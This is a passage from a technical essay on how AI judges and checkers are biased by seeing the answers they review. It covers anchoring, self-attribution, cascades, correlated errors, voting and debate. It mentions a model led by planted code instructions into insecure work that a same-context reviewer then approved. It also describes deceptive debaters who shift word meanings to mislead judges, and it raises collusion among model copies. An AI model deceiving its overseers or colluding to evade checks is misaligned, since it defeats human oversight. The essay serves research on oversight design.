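The largest gain on biographies, 7.7 points, came from adding a separate step that compares the draft with the independent answers and so hides neither. Moving from joint to factored added 2.9 points. Independent answers can correct a draft only if they are compared with it, and the comparison seems to work better as a task of its own. It probably also depends on the earlier isolation, because an answer copied from the draft would never disagree with it. Dhuliawala and colleagues did not try the comparison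 step with answers from the joint variant, a test that would have shown how much of the 7.7 points required independence.

Llama could correct its lists from memory because it was more accurate when answering individual questions than when listing items. Only about 17% of the items in its Wikidata lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. Its wrong answers, however, can remove right items from a list. In the two-step variant, the average number of wrong items per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right items also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. A designer who needs complete lists might not accept losing about a third of the right items.

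The comparison step also increases the number of prompts. Factor+revise uses one prompt for the draft, one per sentence to write questions, and two per fact to answer and compare. A one-sentence answer with three trial figures would need 1 + 1 + (2 × 3) = 8 prompts.

### Open questions and yes/no questions

A verification question can reveal the answer the designer meant to hide. "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" contains the whole claim, whereas "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" leaves out the place. On the harder lists, the factored variant reached a precision of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. A fixed template that asked whether each item answered the original query did worse, at 0.16.

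In the joint variant, where the model can see the claim anyway, open and yes/no questions both scored 0.15. This fits the explanation that yes/no questions do harm by revealing the claim. The difference of 0.03 is small for 55 questions, but Dhuliawala and colleagues also saw ChatGPT tend to agree with the fact in a yes/no question whether it was right or wrong.

Open questions have their own weakness, since they may be about something other than the claim. The paper illustrates the comparison step with a draft that mentions "the 1845 U.S. annexation of Texas". The verification question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, the answer is 1836, and the comparison is supposed to flag an inconsistency. But these are different events, and both dates are right, so changing the draft to match the answer would introduce an error. A yes/no question about the annexation would have stayed on the subject.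 A designer who uses open questions therefore needs a comparison step that also checks whether the question and the claim concern the same thing.

### Judges that must see the work

Developers often use a language model as a *judge* to read and score another system's output. When the output is a long piece of work, such as a program or a set of changes to a database, the judge usually has to see it. Giving the judge tools might make it hard to mislead, because it can then run the program or query the database itself.

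*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four judges on five sets of tasks. Each judge received a full record of what an AI agent had done, along with tools to inspect the result. It assessed each piece of work three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with one sentence added to the judge's instructions, saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. Automatic tests supplied the true result.

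The false reviews overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, and every judge was affected on every set of tasks. This shows what can happen when a brief reveals the expected result. The experiment doesn't measure what happens when a checker sees a figure it could have worked out, because the false sentence is a verdict on the candidate answer rather than the answer itself.

In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the false review, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and answered "yes", the agent had succeeded, with 0.99 confidence. With the review, the judge ran similar checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it deferred to the expert and answered "no" with 0.7 confidence. Because the two verdicts are opposite, the judge's assessment changed by much more than the difference between 0.99 and 0.7.

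In 67–75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. The smaller open-weight judges more often invented evidence or stopped looking too early. Having the judge investigate for longer may not help, since the Claude judges reversed correct verdicts slightly more often in runs with more steps. But the correlations are weak (0.21 and 0.23), and difficult cases may both take longer and be easier to get wrong.

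The effect of a remark depended heavily on its wording. In a related test, in which the judge looked for particular kinds of error, telling the judge that the errors were present had far more effect than asking it to check for them. "Definitely" had more effect than "might", and an expert's opinion had more effect than another AI judge's. Even when the reviewer admitted to having only skimmed the work, about one in ten correct verdicts changed.

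False claims of failure also overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did on four of the five task sets. In the proposer and validator setup described above, the validator always reads a claim that something is wrong, so it may be too ready to agree. A designer could test for this by giving it some invented errors.

Instructing Claude Sonnet 4.6 to distrust earlier reviews reduced the share of right verdicts it reversed from 18% to 5%. It also reduced the share of wrong verdicts it corrected from 30% to 12%, because the added sentence about an earlier review always contradicted the judge and so was sometimes right. Leaving that sentence out would avoid the 18% of harmful reversals but lose the 30% of corrections. If the judge is right by itself in a share c of cases, leaving the sentence out gives better accuracy when 0.18c > 0.30(1 − c), which means when c is above 62.5%.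 Only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation, so in many of the others the judge may simply have agreed with a reviewer who happened to be right.

Warnings do not always work. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied judges that could see scores from an earlier evaluation. Neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the influence of those scores, though the paper tested both on only one combination of model and numerical task.

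A supervisor also can't count on the judge's explanation to reveal the influence. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose between pairs of answers, with made-up labels for who had written each one and when. On everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, but 42% when the researchers swapped the labels. None of the judges' explanations mentioned a label. A judge rarely needs to know an answer's author, date or earlier scores, so a designer can usually remove them even when the judge has to see the answer.

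### Reviewing work in the same conversation or a fresh one

The conversation that produced an answer can also influence its review. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of teaching slides, recommends sending only the changed lines of a program to a fresh instance instead of asking the instance that wrote them whether it missed anything. This advice is now common, but the evidence for it depends on whether the reviewer is rating the work or looking for faults.

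Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied ratings across ten models. In their main coding test, a model wrote a patch (a set of changes meant to fix a problem in a program) and then rated how likely it was to be correct. The model gave this rating in the same response as the patch, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a fresh context where the patch appeared in the user's message. The software's own tests showed which patches worked.

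The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working from failing patches using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same response. Staying in the conversation raised its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of working ones, which makes a safety check more likely to pass bad patches. In another test, where instructions planted in the code had led the model to write something insecure, staying in the conversation made it up to five times as likely to approve the result.

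A developer who tests a reviewer on a fixed collection of other models' work would miss this bias. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches that GPT-5 had written, the AUROC was 0.99 even when the conversation was arranged to look as though Sonnet had written them. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) studied fault-finding and got a much weaker result. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model look for them. Reviews in a fresh session had an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for reviews in the original session, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second review in the original session did clearly worse, at 21.7%.

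The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage for reviews in fresh sessions over a single review in the original session. Song withdrew that claim after finding that it came from only one of three runs. An audit found that 92% of the findings in another run appeared word for word in the script that had written the results file, so Song excluded that run. The remaining records for these conditions are transcriptions rather than raw model output, which makes them weak evidence for or against an advantage.

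The two studies may have reached different results because they tested different tasks. Leniency toward one's own work directly distorts a rating. But Song's reviewers found little more than a quarter of the planted errors in either kind of session, which suggests that they mostly failed to notice the errors rather than noticing and excusing them. A fresh context can make a reviewer less lenient without helping it find more errors.

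Designers may also not need to conceal who wrote the work. Khullar and colleagues found that telling a fresh instance "you wrote this" typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias arose when the work appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier turn. Xiao and Yu told search agents that earlier work was either their own or someone else's, and detected no effect on how readily the agents abandoned a failing strategy. However, *Who Flips?* (2026) reports that seven models gave up their answers more often, by an average of 7.1 percentage points, when told that a counterargument was their own. Leaving the label out is the safer choice because it has no downside.

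Even without a label, a model may favour its own style. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine models rate more than 5,000 answers, and used human ratings to account for real differences in quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave higher scores to their own answers and to those of related models, although Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. A fresh context can't remove this bias, because the answer itself triggers it.

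### Committing to an answer before seeing the candidate

A checker can sometimes do both jobs if it does them in the right order. In *commit-then-reveal*, the checker works out and records its own answer before seeing the candidate. In the drug example, it would write "8 on A, 9 on B, difference −1" before learning that the candidate answer is 1. It can then look for the cause of the disagreement and report a dropped minus sign, which a checker that never saw the candidate could not do.

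Forensic scientists developed the same idea for human examiners. DNA from a crime scene is often degraded or mixed, and an analyst who already knows a suspect's profile may read an ambiguous signal as a match. In 2008, Krane and colleagues proposed *sequential unmasking*, in which the analyst interprets the crime-scene sample and records the result before seeing the suspect's profile. In 2015, Dror and colleagues proposed a version that lets examiners revise their first interpretation within limits if they document the change. Logging an AI checker's first answer would likewise let a supervisor see what changed after the checker saw the candidate answer.

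An early version for language models appeared in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a test in which a model scores chat assistants. They noticed that GPT-4 could solve some maths problems on its own but still accepted wrong solutions to them. In their *reference-guided* method, the judge first solved the problem separately, then judged with its own solution in the prompt as a reference. On a small set of maths questions, this cut the judge's failure rate from 70% to 15%. The judge still saw everything when it gave its overall verdict, so it could ignore its own solution.

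A stricter method accepts the candidate only if it matches an answer the judge has already recorded. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) compared this with telling a judge to solve the problem and check the candidate against its solution. The problems were school maths, and the candidates came from small Qwen3 models. The judge could see the candidate under both methods. It accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to solve and check, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate. The order of the work therefore seems to have mattered more than strict hiding.

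Zhou also gives a limit on the errors that an independent judge can make. Let s be the judge's accuracy when it solves these problems alone. It accepts a wrong candidate only if it has produced the same wrong answer, which can't happen more often than it is wrong at all. Therefore

P(accept | candidate wrong) ≤ 1 − s.

The limit in Zhou's test was about 7%, so a judge that accepted 71.9% of wrong answers can't have been working independently, regardless of its instructions. A designer can use the same comparison to test for anchoring. It requires only the judge's accuracy when working alone and how often it accepts answers known to be wrong.

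The inequality doesn't cover correct answers that the judge rejects. A judge that solves 60% of the problems alone will reject about 40% of correct candidates if it accepts only answers that match its own. Matching also requires answers that a program can compare, so it works better for numbers or dates than for safety assessments. Zhou's models were small and were prevented from writing out their reasoning, so the effect may not be the same size in current models.

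Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tried the method with more recent models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote batches of solutions to small programming tasks, and an automatic search repeatedly kept the highest-scoring ones. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests showed whether each program was correct.

One task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. The winning program also merged ranges that neither overlapped nor touched, turning 1–2 and 3–4 into 1–4. The judge found the faulty line, described what it did, and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. In two runs of 96 programs each, 90 programs in one run and 93 in the other scored highly despite failing the hidden tests. When the judge had to write its own solution first and compare the candidates with it, that number fell to 0 in both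 runs.

The same change made scoring worse on another task, reading durations written as text. Wrongly high scores rose from 37 and 41 out of 96 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution wrongly accepted badly formed durations, so the search now rewarded programs that made the same mistake. Gozel says the method moves the anchor from the candidate to the judge's answer.

A designer can estimate this risk beforehand by having the judge solve the tasks several times and scoring its solutions with tests it hasn't seen. Opus 4.8 failed the duration task in all three attempts. It solved the merging task in only one of three, so its perfect record in judging that task may have depended partly on committing to a good solution. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved the merging task every time, and as a judge it wrongly gave high scores to only 4 of 96 programs even without committing first. Gozel's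 study is small, but it suggests choosing a checker by how well it does the task rather than by general strength.

Gozel examined 24 ready-made judge configurations in standard software, all for tasks where it would make sense for the judge to commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate. None required this. Nine included an instruction to work through the problem step by step with the candidate already in view, which is similar to the instruction that failed in Zhou's test.

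### When the checker makes the same mistake

Hiding the answer does little if the checker would have reached it anyway. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this on questions about medical images. When a model had wrongly accepted an answer, the researchers hid that answer and had the model solve the question again. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer was compatible with the original error. The model misread the image in the same way without seeing the answer, so anchoring alone doesn't explain these errors.

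A different model may misread different things. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared pairs of reviews on the same 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the work together found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the outside models, so the gain may have come from the outside model's ability rather than its independence.

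*Verification Mirage* also proposes a way to use a disagreement without assuming that the independent answer is right. When the new answer differs from the candidate, the system works out the smallest visible feature that would tell them apart. It then asks a fresh instance about that feature alone, without showing it either answer. In the drug example, one instance has reported 1 for the third trial and another has reported −1. The orchestrator would send a third instance the trial report and ask, "On which drug did blood pressure fall further?"

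## Hiding subtasks' answers from one another

The third instance in that example sees neither earlier answer, so it can't repeat one of them. Whenever several instances work on one task, the designer has to decide whether to hide their answers from one another. The case for hiding them depends on what the designer wants to learn from the instances' agreement.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose three checkers each give the right verdict 80% of the time, and the system goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the checkers always err together, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single checker. If they err together on half the questions and independently on the rest, the majority is right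 84.8% of the time, the average of those two figures.

Shared errors do more damage to the meaning of a unanimous verdict. These figures assume that the only possible verdicts are "right" and "wrong":

| How the three checkers err | Majority is right | All three agree | Unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 89.6% | 52.0% | 98.5% |
| One shared draw half the time | 84.8% | 76.0% | 86.3% |
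| Always together | 80.0% | 100% | 80.0% |

As the checkers' errors become more dependent on one another, the checkers agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A supervisor who sees only the verdicts may take the extra agreement as a sign of reliability. Hiding the checkers' answers from one another prevents copying, which is one cause of this dependence.

### How copying spreads

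In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani and two other economists described how people who choose in turn can end up ignoring their own judgement, which is called an *information cascade*. Suppose equally reliable checkers answer one after another, and each sees the earlier verdicts. The first two report what they find. If both say a figure is right and the third finds it wrong, the third's best guess is still that the figure is right, because two findings outweigh one. The fourth learns nothing from the third's verdict, which would have been the same whatever the third found. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and every later checker repeats the verdict of the first two.

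The first two checkers are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. If they disagree, the process in effect starts again with the next two. A long line of checkers therefore settles on the wrong verdict in about 5.9% of cases (0.04 / 0.68), however many more join. A blind majority of eleven such checkers would be wrong only 1.2% of the time. With just three checkers, the majority is right 89.6% of the time whether they judge blind or in sequence, but three matching verdicts are right 98.5% of the time when given blind and 94.1% when given in sequence.

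Those checkers copy only when copying is the best guess. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models do by adapting Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose unfamiliar songs with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. Instances of 13 models, each with an invented persona, picked four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and said which they would recommend. For each model, one group of 1,440 instances saw no information about other instances' recommendations. Sixteen groups of 720 saw a running count of earlier recommendations, and half of these groups also saw the songs ranked by popularity.

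Showing the counts moved every model's recommendations away from the blind group's. The average shift was about nine times as large as in the human data when the songs were in random order, and four times as large when they were sorted by popularity. For all 13 models, when the songs were sorted by popularity, the first 30 instances' choices predicted later popularity better than the blind group's tastes did. Human choices drifted back towards the blind ranking in 15 of 16 groups, but the models' choices drifted back much less consistently.

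The human comparison is rough, because people heard the songs and the models only read lyrics. Choosing songs also has no right answer, so a checker that can consult a document may have more reason to keep its own answer. More capable models were influenced less by others' choices, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list was ordered by popularity.

### Right answers lost, wrong answers repaired

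In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had 23 open-weight models answer questions with known answers, first alone and then after reading scripted answers from other models. The table shows how often a model replaced a correct answer with the peers' wrong one on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge), GPQA (hard science questions) and SimpleQA (factual questions answered in free text).

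| What the model read | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four peers with the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, which gave a model little basis for keeping them. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that models had kept when one peer gave a wrong answer. With four wrong peers, models still changed 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones, but models changed their answers less often in their stronger subjects.

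A designer could tell instances to keep their answers when peers disagree, but then they would also ignore peers who are right. Hussain and Nielbo measured this effect by showing models that had first answered wrongly a group of peers who all gave the correct answer. The prompt that best protected correct answers on MMLU preserved an extra 7.9% of them, but it lowered the rate at which models accepted corrections by 15.3 percentage points. Five different prompts all had roughly the same tradeoff. A prompt can make a model favor its own answer or its peers' answers, but if the model sees only those answers, no wording can help it determine which is right.

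Requiring models to reason step by step before answering avoided the trade in subjects such as mathematics, where they could derive the answer. They kept 7.2 points more of their correct answers and accepted 9.6 points more corrections. In subjects that depend on recall, neither figure changed much. The models could see the peers' answers while they reasoned, so the experiment doesn't show how much more they would gain by committing to an answer before seeing the peers' answers.

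*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from tests of four small models. In its baseline, three of six peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers in that baseline and 62.9% when all six peers were wrong. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers in the baseline and 51.5% when all six peers were correct. The baseline partly explains why wrong peers had the larger effect, since it already favoured the correct answer and left six correct peers less to add. Questions that a model first gets wrong are also likely to be harder. In Hussain and Nielbo's MMLU test, models corrected 59.6% of their wrong answers when shown correct peers, more than twice the share of correct answers they abandoned when shown wrong ones.

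Whether showing the answers helps therefore depends on how often the siblings are right when the instance is wrong. Both experiments used scripted peers, so this rate could be set at will. In a real system the siblings are often copies of the same model, and they are least likely to be right on the questions where the instance needs help.

### Debate compared with a blind vote

In *multi-agent debate*, instances answer a question, read one another's answers, and revise their own over several rounds before voting. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of the discussion from the effect of counting several answers. It averaged accuracy over seven tests, with five instances in each debate or vote.

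| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of nine debate set-ups | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Blind majority vote | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate outscored blind voting on some individual tests. On arithmetic, however, Qwen scored 99% with a blind vote and 67% after five rounds of debate in which each instance read all the others' answers.

Choi and colleagues explain the weak results with a model in which an instance adds each answer it reads to its existing evidence. Suppose an instance has three units of belief in the right answer and two in a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It then reads the answer of a sibling with the same beliefs. The sibling is right with probability 0.6, which raises the instance's belief in the right answer to 4/6, and wrong with probability 0.4, which lowers it to 3/6. The average is unchanged, at 0.6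 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6. This property makes the process a *martingale*. Further rounds can move the instances towards agreement, but they don't make the average instance more accurate.

The martingale argument assumes that an instance gives a correct answer no more weight than a wrong one. If good arguments persuade more easily than bad ones, debate can help. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale model with one by Hu and colleagues in which debate can beat a vote. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports real debates that depart from the martingale, with larger gains where the initial independent answers included more correct proposals to build on. Even when debate helps, the instances need to answer separately before they talk.

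The best method also depends on the task. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that voting improved results by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, while consensus methods did 2.8% better on knowledge tasks. For the narrower task of judging whether an answer is correct, *SLMJury* (2026) found that no debate among small models beat the debate's strongest member working alone.

### When one instance knows something the others don't

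If every instance receives the same prompt, messages between them can't add information about the answer, as *PACE* (2026) sets out formally. At most, the messages apply more computation to information every instance already has. But if the context partition gives instances different documents, they must exchange some information to combine the evidence. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) treats this as the complementary case to debate.

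In the drug example, suppose the second trial's report mentions in a footnote that the third trial's results table was later corrected. Only the second checker reads this footnote. Ten checkers could read the third report without seeing one another's answers and all wrongly confirm the uncorrected figure, because none of them had the second report.

Psychologists call a problem of this kind a *hidden profile*. Members of a group can identify the right choice only by pooling their information. Groups of people handle such problems badly. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which groups talked much more about facts they all had than about facts only one member had. It adds that groups of language models reproduce many of these failures on HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In a test reported in *PACE*, splitting the evidence could not help unless each instance disclosed its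 private criteria, which happened on only 6% of the items.

Letting instances talk is therefore not enough. A brief can include a request for the missing material: "List any correction, caveat or change of method you found that affects another trial." The orchestrator can then send the footnote to the third trial's checkers and withhold the second checker's opinion of the answer. This gives those checkers the fact they lacked while keeping the verdicts separate.

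### The same mistake without any contact

Even completely hiding subtasks' answers from one another doesn't remove the errors that instances bring with them. Copies of one model share all their training, and different models, which a designer might use instead, also often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared every pair of models in two large collections of multiple-choice answers. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the rate was 42.3%, against 12.7% expected at random.

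Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more in their errors, but so did pairs of accurate models that shared neither. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so models would be expected to agree more than if they picked at random. That agreement can still do harm, because tempting wrong answers are what a panel of checkers most needs to catch. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

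Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that allows for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They call it *chance adjusted probabilistic agreement*, or CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they always agree. For example, two independent models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3), so they would agree on 65.3% of questions. If two models with that accuracy agree on 80% of questions, κ = (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities that models assign to every option, so it also counts near-agreement.

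Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy, compared each with similarly accurate models from other developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without a reference solution. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84, and the relationship remained after controlling for the judged model's accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. These results are correlational, and Goel and colleagues say that proving a causal effect would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

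Later work has measured how much this costs a panel. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, n judges carry about as much statistical information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The three checkers who share a draw half the time have ρ = 0.5, so they count as 3 / 2 = 1.5 checkers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured ρ for judges choosing the better of two responses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a task in which judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with the majority view of 100 people as the standard.

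| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | ρ | Equivalent independent judges | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 68% | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |

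A majority vote of three independent judges, each 92% accurate, would be correct about 98% of the time, but the three frontier models' majority vote was correct 93.3% of the time. Kohli estimates that the nine-model panel would have been about 94% accurate if the models' errors had been independent. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Better ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

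Faulty answer keys may account for some of the correlation, because accurate judges would all be marked wrong on the same items. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the labels at random and saw little effect on ρ for the open-weight judges. But those judges make many errors of their own. For judges that are right 92% of the time, a few bad labels could make up a sizeable share of their apparent shared error.

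Mixing strong and weak models lowers the correlation, since a frontier judge and an open-weight judge had an average ρ of only 0.07. But the weaker judges also make more errors, and the mixed panel did worse than the three frontier models even though it had the most independent information in the table. Mixing models seems to help when the judges are about equally good. On a second dataset, about safety, the frontier models were only slightly better than the others, and the mixed panel beat them by 71.3% to 68.0%.

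Changing the prompt is a weaker remedy. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The average correlation was 0.53 between configurations from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so another prompt for the same family added little.

### A million steps with blind votes

Blind voting by copies of a single model can nevertheless work extremely well if most of its errors are random slips. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, demonstrated this on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, handles each move as follows:

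1. An instance receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It sees nothing else of the history.
2. It returns the next move and the position that results.
3. The system discards the reply if it is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), since both suggest that the model has become confused.
4. Further instances answer from the same context without seeing one another's replies, until one answer has three more votes than any other.
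5. The system passes the winning position to the instances that handle the next move.

With GPT-4.1 mini, a small model even then, the system completed every move correctly. Let p be the chance that one reply is right, and suppose the only rival is a single wrong answer. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance of choosing correctly is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

Short replies were wrong about once in 1,000, so a run without voting would contain about 1,000 errors. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes (k = 2) cuts the chance of an error to about one in a million per move, but the whole run would still fail about 65% of the time. With k = 3, the chance of an error per move is one in a billion, and the run would fail about once in 1,000 attempts. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks need few extra votes.

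The formula also shows when voting does harm. If p is 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead makes this worse. Voting over separate samples can correct a mistake that the model makes occasionally, but it reinforces one that the model usually makes. In a preliminary test on 10,000 positions, two runs of GPT-4.1 mini never erred on the same position, but in the full run a few positions had repeated errors, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding confused replies reduced these repeated errors, and Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each sample if a task produces more of them.

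The Towers of Hanoi suits the method for several reasons. The current position of the disks captures everything that matters about earlier moves, so a tiny context loses almost nothing. The prompt supplies the strategy, so the instance only has to carry it out. Moves are about equally hard throughout, and a program can check whether two replies match. The designers also knew the right answer for every position, so they could measure p before paying for the full run.

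Many oversight tasks have few of these properties. In a review of whether a model is safe to deploy, a detail on page 10 may matter only because of something on page 200, and nobody knows beforehand what a summary of the first 199 pages should include. Two sound judgements may use different words, so another model has to decide whether they match before the votes can be counted. If most samples share a misconception, the misconception will win the vote. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that finding the strategy is a different problem from following it, and that some important tasks may not divide into small enough steps. In their early experiments on having instances divide the task, the task was multiplying long numbers, which still has exact answers.

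### Votes on one question and steps in a chain

In MAKER, the instances that vote on a move don't see one another's replies, because a lead in votes is informative only if each vote is a separate attempt. The instances that vote on the next move must see the position that won, because their move depends on it.

The drug example has the same structure. Three checkers reading the third trial to settle one figure are voting, so each should answer before seeing the others' answers. The instance that computes the mean works at a later step and needs the figures from all three trials. If the orchestrator hid those figures from it, that instance would have to reread every trial report, and the system would lose the benefit of the earlier votes.

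Some subtasks, such as verification questions about different claims in one draft, fall between votes on the same question and steps in a chain. The chain-of-verification results didn't clearly favor answering such questions together or separately. A designer can decide by asking what an instance would do with a sibling's answer. The checker of the second trial doesn't need the third trial's figure, and seeing it could only influence how the checker reads the second. But if the second trial's report gives pressure "relative to the baseline in our earlier trial", meaning the first, the checker can't finish without a number from the first trial's checker.

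Passing on a result also passes on any mistake in it. In MAKER, a wrong position would have misled every later instance, however carefully each one worked. The blind vote therefore has to come before the result is passed on, while the instances can still disagree. If the baseline from the first trial matters to the second, several checkers should read it separately, and the second trial's checker should receive the number they agree on, with the passage it came from.

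## Questioning separate copies of a model, and the risk of collusion

Most of the instances described so far made mistakes because they copied, misread or guessed, not because they were trying to get a false answer accepted. A supervisor who suspects that an instance is trying to do this can also use separate contexts to question several copies of it and compare their answers, much as a detective questions suspects in separate rooms.

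### A word with two meanings

In *debate*, a proposed method of oversight, two AI systems defend different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either decides which is right. Each debater tries to win, whereas the instances in the multi-agent debates described earlier revise their answers and then vote. A team at OpenAI tested the idea in 2019 with people in every role. Debaters who understood a tricky physics problem argued in front of judges who didn't. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide.

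*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from weak parts of their arguments. The team responded by narrowing the debates. Each debater supports an answer with a few short claims, the opponent objects to some of them, and the next round deals with only one of those objections. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate, so the judge has to settle only one small claim. But this let dishonest debaters change the meaning of a word from one round to the next.

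In the team's example, a dishonest debater says that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are really 8. The dispute narrows to the primes up to 10. There are four of these (2, 3, 5 and 7), but the debater says five, counting three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". Whether this is wrong in the count or in the sum depends on whether "between" includes 5:

| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | "Two primes are between 5 and 10" | "3 + 2 makes 5 primes up to 10" |
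|---|---|---|
| Includes 5 | True: 5 and 7 | Wrong: 5 counts twice |
| Excludes 5 | False: only 7 | Right way to add: the ranges don't overlap |

The debater includes 5 if the opponent challenges the count, but excludes it if the opponent challenges the sum. Either defence works on its own, and a judge who concentrates on the last round sees only one of them.

In this example the opponent could ask what "between" means. That is harder when the judge doesn't know the subject and arguments are limited to 250 characters. One physics debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the total displacement of the ice and air doesn't. Barnes and colleagues found several more ambiguities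 in the same phrase, including whether "displacement" referred to the volume under the water or to the effect of the iceberg's weight.

### Asking an earlier copy

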